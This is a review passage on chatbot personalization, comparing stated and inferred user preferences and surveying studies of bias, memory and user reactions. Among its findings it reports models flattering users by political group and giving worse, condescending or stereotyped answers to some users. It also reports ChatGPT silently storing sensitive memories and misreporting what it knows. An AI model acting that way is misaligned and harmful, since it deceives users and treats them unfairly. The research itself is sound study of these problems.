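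Zhao and colleagues caution that this similarity doesn't prove the question caused the replies. The models may have absorbed a group's moral outlook instead of learning to flatter. Models trained for Democrats affirmed the people who wrote the posts more warmly but were less accepting of their version of events, so a single sycophancy score would hide much of the change. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups could be due to chance in training.

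In these tests, the researchers fixed the group in advance, so no user stated one and the models had nothing to infer one from. If a company offered such models, users would experience the side effects whether they chose their group or the system guessed it.

### Worse answers for some groups

Differences in quality are harder to defend than differences in opinion, because nobody prefers a worse answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short user biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a home outside the US. They also withheld information and sounded condescending more often. These models are now old, and they did not have to infer the user's group because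 the biographies stated it.

Haq and Saldías compared users stating their identity with users implying it through dialect. They had two small open models complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a line in which the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. Others left out that line and were written in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

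One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, often failed to complete the sentence, usually replying with a request for the full prompt. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. When only dialect suggested the user's race, the gap was 0.6 points. The introductory line seems to have made these failures more common whatever race it stated. Gemma failed 95 times on standard English without the line, about 420 times on average when the user said he was White or Singaporean, and 630 times when he said he was Black. The other model never failed in this way.

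The requests in dialect got slightly more negative completions, which the researchers interpret as a loss of protection. But blunter answers can be better, as with a sentence about a former congressman. Both models gave mostly vague replies about legal trouble to users who had said they were Black or Singaporean, while the dialect requests got replies that mentioned his conviction or time in prison. Wang and colleagues also warn that tests with stated identities can greatly exaggerate the differences real users encounter.

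Weak English in a request can lower the quality of the answer, even if the user never mentions their language skills. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English several times, at set levels of skill in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale, using a good translation of each request to see what the user had meant.

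On the four-point skill scales kept in the analysis, each extra point was associated with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher, so the rating gap between the bottom and top of a single skill scale was between about half and twice the gap between the models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they answered poorly organized requests with less organized writing. This is a particular problem for people who use an assistant to make up for weak English.

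This study doesn't show that the models inferred the users' background. A vague request gives any reader less information, and the ratings agreed only moderately with human ones. If vague requests are the cause, telling a model to ignore the user's group won't help, but training it on poorly written requests might.

Together, the findings of Poole-Dayan and Zhou and colleagues suggest that people with weak English can get worse answers whether they mention it or not. That counts against relying on either declared profiles or silent inference to protect them, though it doesn't show that assistants should ignore what people say they prefer.

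### Training models to be consistent

Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect that two people got different answers to the same question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose also scoring the relationship between answers. One version of their training objective is

maximize over θ: L(θ) + λ × E[φ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the ordinary training score. φ is 0 if a set of answers is consistent in the required way and −1 if it isn't. E is the average, and λ sets the weight given to consistency.

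The standard for consistency depends on the question. When a user's background is irrelevant, the developer applies the same-answer view in training by changing only the background and penalizing the model if its answers vary with it.

When values matter, Pres and colleagues let the answer depend on a preference profile. Suppose two users have chosen a profile that puts family duty first, and both ask about caring for an aging parent. Their answers should agree on substance and respect that profile. A third user, whose profile puts individual choice first, should get an answer that follows those values instead. If the two profiles don't conflict on a question, such as how to store a parent's insulin, everyone can get the same answer.

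Pres and colleagues reject silent inference more firmly than they reject adaptation. In a footnote, they say that users should provide their group or consent to its use, and that systems should not infer it from protected attributes.

They report no experiment on this use of the method, and acknowledge that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. They also cite work in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. Someone must still decide which questions involve a real conflict of values, and people disagree about that too. The rule for conflicting profiles also penalizes an answer that satisfies both groups, so it could discourage a reply that explains duty and choice equally well.

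### The default answer also suits someone

The main objection to giving everyone the same answer is that a generic answer is not neutral. Wang and colleagues argue that the default user is often a young, educated White man, and that generic answers tend to follow the conventions of rich Western democracies. If so, giving everyone the default answer means giving everyone the answer that suits this user. Some of the evidence for the same-answer view also supports this objection. In the ChatGPT test, answers given without any information about the user shared more words with answers given under the Democratic custom instructions than with those given under the Republican ones (0.32 compared with 0.26), though chance may explain some of that gap.

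Wang and colleagues describe a "personalization double bind", adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji about situations in which people contribute to their own oppression whatever they choose. Members of a marginalized group can turn personalization on and risk being stereotyped by the assistant, or turn it off and get answers designed around somebody else. Wang and colleagues compare those default answers to soap dispensers that work only for white skin. A White man who turns personalization off gives up much less, because the default already suits him fairly well.

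Users may be able to partly avoid stereotyping by stating a preference instead of an identity. A user who writes "start from what I owe my parents" gives an assistant less reason to stereotype than one who writes "I am Nigerian". However, this leaves the extra work to the people whom the default serves badly.

Supporters of the same-answer view can respond by proposing a different default. Wang and colleagues suggest making it less Western, so that majority groups share the discomfort of answers that don't quite fit. When users ask for advice, an assistant could give everyone the same set of reasonable starting points. This works less well when there is room for only a few suggestions, since five dinner ideas can't represent every cuisine.

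The two sides still agree that a user's group should not change the facts or the quality of medical advice, and that language, tone and level of detail can vary. Wang and colleagues also object to job recommendations that differ by group. On food and films, the same-answer view allows for a person's own tastes, while Wang and colleagues think some people reasonably want their culture, race or gender taken into account as well.

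Supporters of giving everyone the same answer and critics who find that default exclusionary disagree most about advice that depends on values. When someone asks about an aging parent, supporters would present the arguments from both duty and choice and let the user decide. Critics would let the answer start from the user's own values.

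## Which predicts preferences better, statement or inference

People who argue over whether users should state their preferences or systems should infer them often cite accuracy figures that measure different things. Some figures compare a group label with evidence about the individual. Others compare what people say they want with what their behavior implies. A few measure whether people like the resulting answer better, which they may not, even if the system has inferred their preferences correctly.

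### A group label or a person's own record

A system predicting whether someone will find a comment toxic could use the person's age, gender and country, or their ratings of earlier comments. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) compares these kinds of evidence on six datasets, covering political opinions in the US and UK, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgments and preferences between chatbot answers. A language model also turned each person's ratings into a value profile, a short description of values that would explain the ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language.

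They compared the evidence by its "usable information", meaning how much it improves a given model's predictions. They trained one version of a model to predict ratings with the evidence and another version without it, then tested both on people who had not been part of the training:

usable information = average loss without the evidence − average loss with it

The loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the rating the person actually gave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is always 0.50 when the model has no information about the person, 0.60 when it has their past ratings and 0.57 when it has a profile written from those ratings. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 0.737 and 0.811. The ratings carry 0.263 bits of usable information and the profile carries 0.189, so the profile keeps 72% of it.

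On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. As the invented numbers show, that can be a large share of a small improvement. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants users to be able to check what a system holds about them, because these profiles are only a few readable sentences.

Demographic details usually did not improve predictions by a statistically significant amount. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of answers to US opinion polls, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Value profiles predicted better than demographics on the other four datasets that recorded demographics. Two of those four were too small for firm conclusions, including the only one that recorded which of several chatbot answers people preferred. The solid evidence for value profiles over demographics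 therefore comes from judgments of hate speech and toxicity. Combining a profile with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

Groups based on behavior did better. The researchers assigned each person to whichever of a few value profiles best predicted their ratings, an approach similar to the hidden-group models described earlier. Two such groups kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on US political opinion, and eight groups predicted about as well as a separate profile for each person. On all three large datasets with demographics, these groups predicted preferences better than the best single demographic category, without using more groups. On political opinion, they largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives. On toxicity, they cut across the demographic categories almost evenly, so a system with only demographic data could not have found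 them.

The quality of a written profile also depends on the model that writes it. In *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), a small model and GPT-4 each described 50 famous people from examples of answers those people would supposedly prefer, without being given their names. The small model's descriptions had barely more words in common with an accurate description of the right person than with one of a random person (0.23 compared with 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-4 did slightly better, at 0.29 compared with 0.26. Simply adding descriptions to a model's instructions improved its predictions on questions that divide people, such as politics, but worsened them on the everyday questions each person might ask. GPT-4 also decided which answers the celebrities would prefer, and human annotators agreed with it 78% of the time, so these results show what helps a model predict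 GPT-4's judgments of people's preferences.

Demographic labels are more useful for estimating how opinion varies across a population than for predicting one user's preferences. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicted how people in 131 countries would answer survey questions. A model wrote several different views for each demographic group, and the method averaged the answers those views implied. Its error was 8% to 26% lower than that of an earlier method based on broad communities. The method succeeds by allowing people in the same group to disagree, so a label can still reveal little about one user.

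None of this settles whether users should state their preferences. The value profiles were inferred from people's ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be better for people to create their own.

### Saying what you want or showing it

The most direct comparison of stated and revealed preferences comes from an experiment on gambling. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people in the US choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and could earn more if the AI chose well. They then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

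| What Claude knew about the person | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| A description Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Past choices predicted preferences better than written instructions by three percentage points, and answers to just two well-chosen lottery questions did as well as the instructions. Descriptions that Claude wrote from the choices predicted about as well as the raw choices, so text could capture nearly all the information in them. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's instructions. The model mattered, since descriptions by GPT-5.4 did no better than the instructions people wrote. If Claude's result extends to assistants, a system could draft a profile from someone's behavior and let them edit it, instead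 of presenting an empty box.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Choices predicted preferences better for 46% of participants, instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked participants which method the AI should use. Among those for whom one method was better, 56% picked it, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Letting users decide how an assistant learns about them gives them control, but it may not make the assistant more accurate.

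This experiment gives only limited support to silent inference. The participants knew that the AI would learn from their choices, so they gave evidence openly, like users who set up an assistant by comparing sample answers. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, whereas a chat about tax forms is much weaker evidence of how someone wants to be advised about an ailing parent.

Evidence about chatbot answers is less favorable to both methods. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety in an AI's answers, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The researchers represented each quality by a feature of the text, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. On average, people who said they valued a quality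 more did not favor answers with more of its feature any more strongly than other people did.

People's stated preferences did predict their ratings, however, when the researchers instead scored each model by how other participants perceived it. Those who valued creativity more gave higher ratings to models that others found creative, and the same held on average across the seven qualities. But "be creative" doesn't specify what a developer or a model should change in the text. The strongest predictor of ratings was length, which the survey had not asked about.

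Concrete requests predicted preferences better than general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave more. Their general priorities did not predict this difference. A user filling in custom instructions would therefore probably do better to write "keep answers under 150 words" than "be helpful and factual".

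Neither people's stated priorities nor tastes estimated from their other conversations did much to improve predictions of which answer they would prefer. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everyone likes. People did differ consistently, especially in how long they liked answers to be, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Fradkin, Si and Zervas simulated much larger gains from Arena votes, but those gains depended on the system already knowing each user's tastes.

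Chen and colleagues describe two other studies with similar results. For PRISM-X, researchers invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences added only marginally to training it on everybody's. For LiteraryTaste, 60 readers described what they liked to read and then chose between pairs of creative texts, and their descriptions were of limited use in predicting their choices. These results suggest that a handful of conversations, or a few general adjectives, may give a system too little information for the choice between statement and inference to matter. They don't show that inference predicts preferences better.

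### Preferences that users only hint at

Real users reveal preferences incidentally, for example by asking for help with an email that mentions what they eat. In *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote long chat histories for 1,000 invented users, who mention most of their preferences only in passing. At the end of a history, the user asks for something, and the tested model chooses among four reasonable answers, only one of which fits that user. Six OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

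The scores depended on how typical the preference was. GPT-5 read each preference alone and guessed what sort of person would hold it. A preference counted as stereotypical if the guess matched the invented user, and as anti-stereotypical if the guess was close to the opposite. Accuracy across all models was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones.

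If the models had used only what each user revealed, and the hints were equally clear, the three scores should have been about the same. The gradient suggests that the models combined the hints with assumptions about what such a person usually likes. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior for the user's group raised the score when the user was typical and lowered it when the user wasn't. The models still used some of the evidence, because even 33.0% is better than chance. But atypical users got a fitting answer only about two-thirds as often as typical ones. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which stereotyped content sometimes overrode an identity the user had stated.

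Since GPT-5 generated both the users and the stereotypes, the gradient could be larger or smaller for real people. GPT-5 may also have written weaker hints for unusual preferences. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without the chat history, which makes it less likely that stereotypical answers were just easier to guess.

The models did worst when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from somebody else's, for instance in a message written by another person. They got only 17.5% of these questions right, which is below chance, though the score varied a lot between models. An assistant that helps a user plan meals for their vegetarian father could easily record the user as vegetarian.

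*PersonaMem-v2* doesn't test how much better the models would do if users stated the same preferences outright. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, do make that comparison, using 100 invented users with ten preferences each. They expressed each preference in four ways:

- The user states it directly.
- The user mentions it explicitly during a conversation about something else.
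- The user implies it through a rhetorical question, a metaphor or an emotional remark.
- The user reveals it gradually by describing experiences over several conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the tested models' answers for awareness of the preference, fit with it and general quality. Scores were highest for direct statements, lower for explicit mentions in passing and lowest for hints. The drop was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other models made little use of preferences when writing freely, so how the user had expressed them mattered less.

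In a related test that revealed preferences gradually, scores also fell as the researchers added more unrelated conversation to the history. For GPT-5, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences recovered about as much of the loss as more elaborate methods did, except with the longest histories. Some of the failures at inference may therefore occur because the model doesn't check the history for preferences.

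Newer systems do better at picking up hints. In *PersonaMem-v2*, training raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters to 55%, above GPT-5. The model was slightly more accurate with a short memory in plain language than with the full chat history, so a profile that users can read doesn't have to be less accurate. By September 2026, *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had reached 62.9% with a model of the same size on what appears to be the same test, though its score fell to 51.9% with longer histories. That method reasons in patterns inside the model, which a user could not check in the same way.

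The most recent results come from *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), published in November, which tested 54 models on records of real users' daily lives, padded with invented events. GPT-5.4 inferred 62.6% of implicit preferences correctly, more than GPT-5 did. The paper concludes that even the newest GPT and Claude models it tested are far from perfect at inferring preferences. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, but they are rising, and the weak results from 2025 do not establish an upper limit.

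Changing preferences remain a problem for inference, although its supporters argue that it keeps up with people's lives better than a profile written last year. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested this with 25 models and 4,245 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, where random guessing would score 20%. All 25 did worse when a preference had changed than when it had stayed the same, and they often answered with the old preference. An assistant that infers preferences can therefore keep using an outdated one, as it can with neglected settings, but the user is less likely to know that the inferred preference is there.

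### From a correct guess to a better answer

All these tests check whether a system can identify a preference. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examines whether this leads to better answers. Paid judges assessed each stage of the process, from chat history to finished answer, using 550 real conversations by 50 users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

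In the first stage, a model lists lasting facts and preferences extracted or inferred from a user's conversations. The annotators found an additional 22% of these attributes problematic when they came from real conversations instead of the synthetic ones that most benchmarks use. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons annotators had marked 1,225 attributes as uncertain. In 53.9% of cases, the extraction model had over-generalized, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In 20.3%, the visible text did not support the attribute. In another 16.1%, the extraction model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as crediting someone with five years in marketing because of a fictional cover letter.

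Many of these errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments to flag poorly supported attributes, which the original model then rewrote or removed. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. In a profile of 125 inferences, the size of the largest in the pilot described earlier, it would cut the number of doubtful entries from about 52 to about 12. But people accepted any attribute the conversation supported, which is a modest standard. An attribute such as "once asked for a French translation" meets it more easily than "is learning French" but is less useful.

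The next stage is deciding which attributes matter for a new request. Each human annotator marked about 20% of them as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the answer could mention creative processes. The five main models' selections matched one another more closely than they matched people's, so checking one model against another would not have exposed the excess. Training that small model on human judgments raised the share of its selections that people endorsed from 27% to 61%.

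In the last stage, the models wrote one answer with the user's attributes and one without. They used only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, so errors from the earlier stages should have had little effect. Even so, people rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above the neutral point, and some open models made their answers worse by personalizing them.

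That figure counts ties as failures, so it doesn't mean that people preferred the generic answer more than half the time. The more serious limitation is that three annotators rated the answers on behalf of strangers, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The actual users might have disagreed with them about which details were helpful. WildChat also identifies users only by internet address, so some "users" may have been several people.

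People rated answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", about the same as answers that used the attribute without mentioning it. Several open models, when acting as judges, rated the explicit answers more highly. If users feel the same way as the human raters, an assistant can mention what it has assumed without making its answer less welcome.

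*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a more favorable result for an assistant that offers unprompted suggestions. In a small study, participants preferred the personalized response in 62% of comparisons. They often cited the timing of a suggestion, its level of detail or whether the assistant had asked before acting. Even critics of group inference accept some adaptation to such preferences about manner, and the result provides little evidence about advice that depends on values.

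Researchers often save money by having a language model judge personalized answers, as Guo and colleagues did. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives reason to distrust these judgments. In that study, real users of a tool that writes personalized research reports said what they liked and disliked. Four AI judges with access to the same material predicted users' satisfaction no better than a rule that always gave the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that all their AI judges overrated personalized answers, and that even the best judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings. Higher scores from an AI judge may therefore show only that an answer looks personalized.

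### Preferences used where they don't belong

Declaring a preference removes the risk of a wrong guess, but the assistant still has to know when it applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. Although the profile is accurate, an assistant that follows it will recommend fast tracks.

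In one study, models saw a request alongside one stated preference and had to decide whether to ignore the preference, consider it among other things or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B, even though the instructions told the models to consider whether the preference applied. In the answers they wrote, the models rarely made the opposite mistake of leaving out a preference that mattered.

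Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst on this test, so the evidence for a general trend is weak. They propose having the model work out why a user with a given intention would phrase the request that way before it decides whether to use what it remembers. On a commercial assistant, this fixed about 80% of the bad answers they had collected.

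Part of the problem seems to arise only when the model has to write something. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested models on either judging whether stored preferences applied or writing an answer that used them selectively. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences on one set of tests when it only had to judge them, but when it wrote answers, GPT-5.4 rated the influence of those same preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

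Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer next made it more inclined to use every preference, though it largely kept its ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Having Gemma decide about each preference before writing cut the influence of unsuitable ones to 1.83, but it also cut the influence of suitable ones from 8.23 to 6.81. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's inclination to use a preference gave a better trade-off, but this requires access to the model's internal scores.

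Unsuitable preferences influence models more when users state them than when they imply them. Jang and colleagues tested six model versions on preferences that users either stated outright or revealed in conversation. On average, stating a preference instead of implying it raised its influence from 6.7 to 7.6 out of 10 for suitable preferences, and from 6.7 to 8.3 for unsuitable ones.

A sentence in a profile is therefore strong evidence of a preference, but it often doesn't specify which requests the preference applies to. This makes it seem more sensible that OpenAI, in an early hidden instruction, warned ChatGPT that a user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Users can presumably help by saying where a preference applies, as in "for work emails, keep drafts short", though none of these experiments tested that.

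### An experiment that could settle it

No published experiment has given the same people answers based on what they declared, on what a system inferred about them and on both, and then asked them which answers they liked. Researchers could run one with volunteers who already use an assistant regularly and agree to share their chat histories. The volunteers would then send new requests of their own, and the same model would answer each request several times using different information:

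| What the model receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No profile | Whether any personalization helps |
| A profile of someone else with the same demographics | How much comes from the group instead of the person |
| A profile the user wrote with the help of a short interview | How well statement works |
| A profile the system inferred from past chats and then verified | How well inference works |
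| The inferred profile after the user has corrected it | Whether combining the two beats either alone |

Users would rate the answers without knowing which kind of profile produced each one. The model would have to avoid phrases that reveal the profile, and the researchers would need to keep the answers to similar lengths or adjust for length, since longer answers tend to get higher ratings. Some requests should depend on values and others should be plain questions of fact, where a good system would ignore the profile. Repeating the test a few months later with the original profiles would show how quickly each kind of profile becomes outdated.

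The results could favor any of the four views. If the corrected profile does best, that supports disclosed inference. If it only does as well as the profile users wrote, inference adds only convenience. If a stranger's profile does as well as the user's own, the benefit comes from the group, and personal histories aren't worth collecting. If no profile improves on the generic answer, the generic answer is good enough, at least for the requests these people make.

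The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose users prefer one method's answers 53% of the time, an edge as small as the one Ellis and Huang found for choices over instructions. Detecting it with the usual standards (an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm) takes about 2,200 comparisons that don't end in a tie, and more in practice because ratings by the same person aren't independent. Testing whether the same edge holds for a minority that makes up a tenth of users would take about 2,200 comparisons from that minority alone. An experiment that recruited people in proportion to their numbers would have to be ten times as large, so recruiting extra people whose preferences are unusual for their group would be much cheaper.

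## What users know about inferred profiles and how they react

Users must know about a profile, have some idea of what it contains and be able to turn it off for their continued use of an assistant to count as evidence that they accept being profiled. Supporters of silent inference can cite continued use as such evidence. Researchers have begun to test whether these conditions hold, mostly with ChatGPT users.

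### Who writes the profile

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied saved memories in data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the US. The participants had requested the data from OpenAI using the right of access in the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. It contained 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

Only 4% of the memories followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, especially in other languages. But Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger analysis, found signs of a request for just 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan.

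Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data under the GDPR, such as a name. It put 7% in the GDPR's specially protected categories, which include health and religion, and 54% of participants had at least one memory in those categories. These figures are approximate because human annotators agreed with the model's labels only 74% of the time.

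GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences like those people put in custom instructions. Others were more revealing, such as a note that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

Garimella likewise found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But 84 memories, from 46 users, were about matters such as addiction, trauma or a mental health crisis, and one recorded the username and password for a student's database. Another 703 identified other people, including users' children, former partners and coworkers, who had no way of knowing about it. GPT-5 labeled the memories, and Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass.

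Sensitive memories can also be useful. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, OpenAI's head of personalization says a nurse recommended four vaccinations for her trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results she had once uploaded, and the nurse agreed. The Axios reporter had a worse experience. When the reporter asked for a portrait based on ChatGPT's memories, it included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married.

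### How much of the profile is inferred

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is based on how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history. The test is generous because common words match by coincidence and the history includes earlier memories, so ChatGPT's own notes count as support for later ones. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

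In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o rated whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the memories rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. If all the ratings are right, about seven of the average user's 32 memories went beyond what the user said.

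So the saved list was mostly facts that ChatGPT had extracted, along with a smaller number of conclusions. Even a user who never asked for the list would recognize most of it.

Both studies cover the older list of saved memories, not the prose profile that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The share of memories that ChatGPT writes unprompted was already so high that it can hardly have risen much. The share that it infers could have changed a lot, but these studies can't show whether it has.

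### Whether users know about it

In April and May 2025, about a year after OpenAI launched memory, Wang and colleagues guided 400 ChatGPT users in the US to the page that lists their memories. Of these, 68% had not known that the feature existed. Even among the 238 who had something stored, 55% had not known. In a parallel group of 400 Gemini users, 67% did not know that Gemini could draw on their search history.

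People who have heard of chatbot memory may still misunderstand it. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), many participants thought that the memory lasted only as long as the chat window was open. Some started a new chat when they wanted to clear it. Someone who believes this could mention an illness in one chat and assume that it won't affect the next.

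Awareness is higher among technical users. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development, 17 of 20 participants were familiar with ChatGPT's personalization. Some participants liked ChatGPT to remember a project but were uncomfortable when it kept personal information across unrelated chats, and one said, "I want it to feel like a machine".

Earlier experiments suggested that users can't reliably find out what a chatbot knows about them by asking it, and ChatGPT can be wrong even about a name. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 251 ChatGPT users said they had put their name in their custom instructions. When they opened a new chat and asked "What is my name?", ChatGPT replied 39% of the time that it did not know. It gave a name to 36 of the 149 users who had not put theirs in the instructions, and the name was wrong for 15 of them.

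In some of these cases the custom instructions may never have reached the model, so a denial doesn't prove that ChatGPT had the name and failed to report it, and the user can't tell which happened.

### What people want a chatbot to personalize

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 people in the US, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and marked the ones they wanted a personalized answer to. The survey defined personalization as automatic customization "based on what a chatbot already knows or has inferred about you", so it covered inference as well as stated preferences.

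| Request | Share who wanted a personalized answer |
|---|---|
| What should I make for dinner tonight? | 66% |
| What should I say about my strengths and weaknesses in an interview? | 63% |
| What qualities should I look for in a long-term partner? | 56% |
| What are some low-risk investments? | 48% |
| What are the symptoms of high blood pressure? | 31% |
| Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize? | 31% |
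| Can you write Python code that calculates a factorial? | 21% |

Even for dinner, a third of people wanted the same answer as everyone else, and almost a third wanted a personalized answer even to a trivia question with only one correct answer. Those who wanted a personalized trivia answer may have been thinking of its tone or length, or they may have ticked boxes without much thought. Either way, the percentages are a rough guide to how much people want a chatbot to change what it tells them.

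People wanted personalization for 49% of requests for advice but only 35% of requests for information. The ranking is more informative than the exact figures, and critics of group adaptation would make a similar distinction between advice and information.

The researchers also asked participants to write an instruction telling a chatbot when to personalize. Twenty-two percent wanted no personalization on work topics, while 9% wanted it only for work. Many instructions were too vague to follow. Supporters of inference could take this as evidence that people can't specify what they want, although many of the same people gave clear answers about individual requests.

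Only 14 of the 1,200 mentioned demographics in these instructions. When asked directly which characteristics should matter, more people chose demographic ones: 37% wanted film suggestions to reflect their gender, and 25% wanted haircut suggestions to reflect their race. Black respondents and women wanted more of this tailoring than White respondents and men did. They also worried more about both stereotyped and generic answers, the double bind described earlier.

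The chatbot's appearance also made a small difference. Some participants saw a picture of a White woman called Kate, some saw a Black woman called Imani, and the rest saw no face. Those who saw Kate wanted personalization for 43.5% of requests, compared with 40.6% for those who saw Imani.

### What they received

For the field study, the 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users each put 13 questions to their own accounts, starting a new chat for each one, and copied the answers back to the researchers. Seven of the questions asked for five recommendations on a subject that the survey had also covered. For each of these, Wang and colleagues calculated

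personalization = 1 − the average share of users who received each of the five most common recommendations

If each of the five most common films went to 40% of users, for example, the score would be 60%. On all seven subjects except cuisines and dating apps, the score was higher than the share of survey respondents who had wanted personalization.

The researchers conclude that chatbots mostly personalize more than people want. That conclusion is shaky because their score counts any variation in recommendations as personalization, and a language model often suggests different films when the same person asks twice. A chatbot that knew nothing about its users could therefore score well above zero. The researchers also compare the score, which is a share of recommendations, with a survey result, which is a share of people.

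The evidence that people got too little personalization for food and dating is stronger, because random variation could only have raised those scores. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users, and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom said they were queer men.

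Differences between groups were mostly small. Both chatbots gave men and women different haircut suggestions, as one would expect. In the Gemini suggestions mentioned earlier, women tended to get credit cards with slightly lower annual fees and neighborhoods with slightly lower household incomes than men did, though a card with a lower fee may be the better deal. No woman could have discovered this pattern from her own five suggestions, so her failure to object doesn't mean she accepted it.

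The researchers in the field study also simulated users by adding a line such as "Keep in mind that I am Black", and GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, only one got that recommendation. In 2025, at least, a person's race seems to have affected ChatGPT's film suggestions much less than it did in the simulations.

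### The fall from 91% to 26%

After looking at their memories, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would use the feature. At the end of the study, once they had seen the answers to all 13 questions, only 26% chose to keep personalization on. For Gemini, the share fell from 92% to 27%. Wang and colleagues present this as users changing their minds after seeing how much the chatbots personalize.

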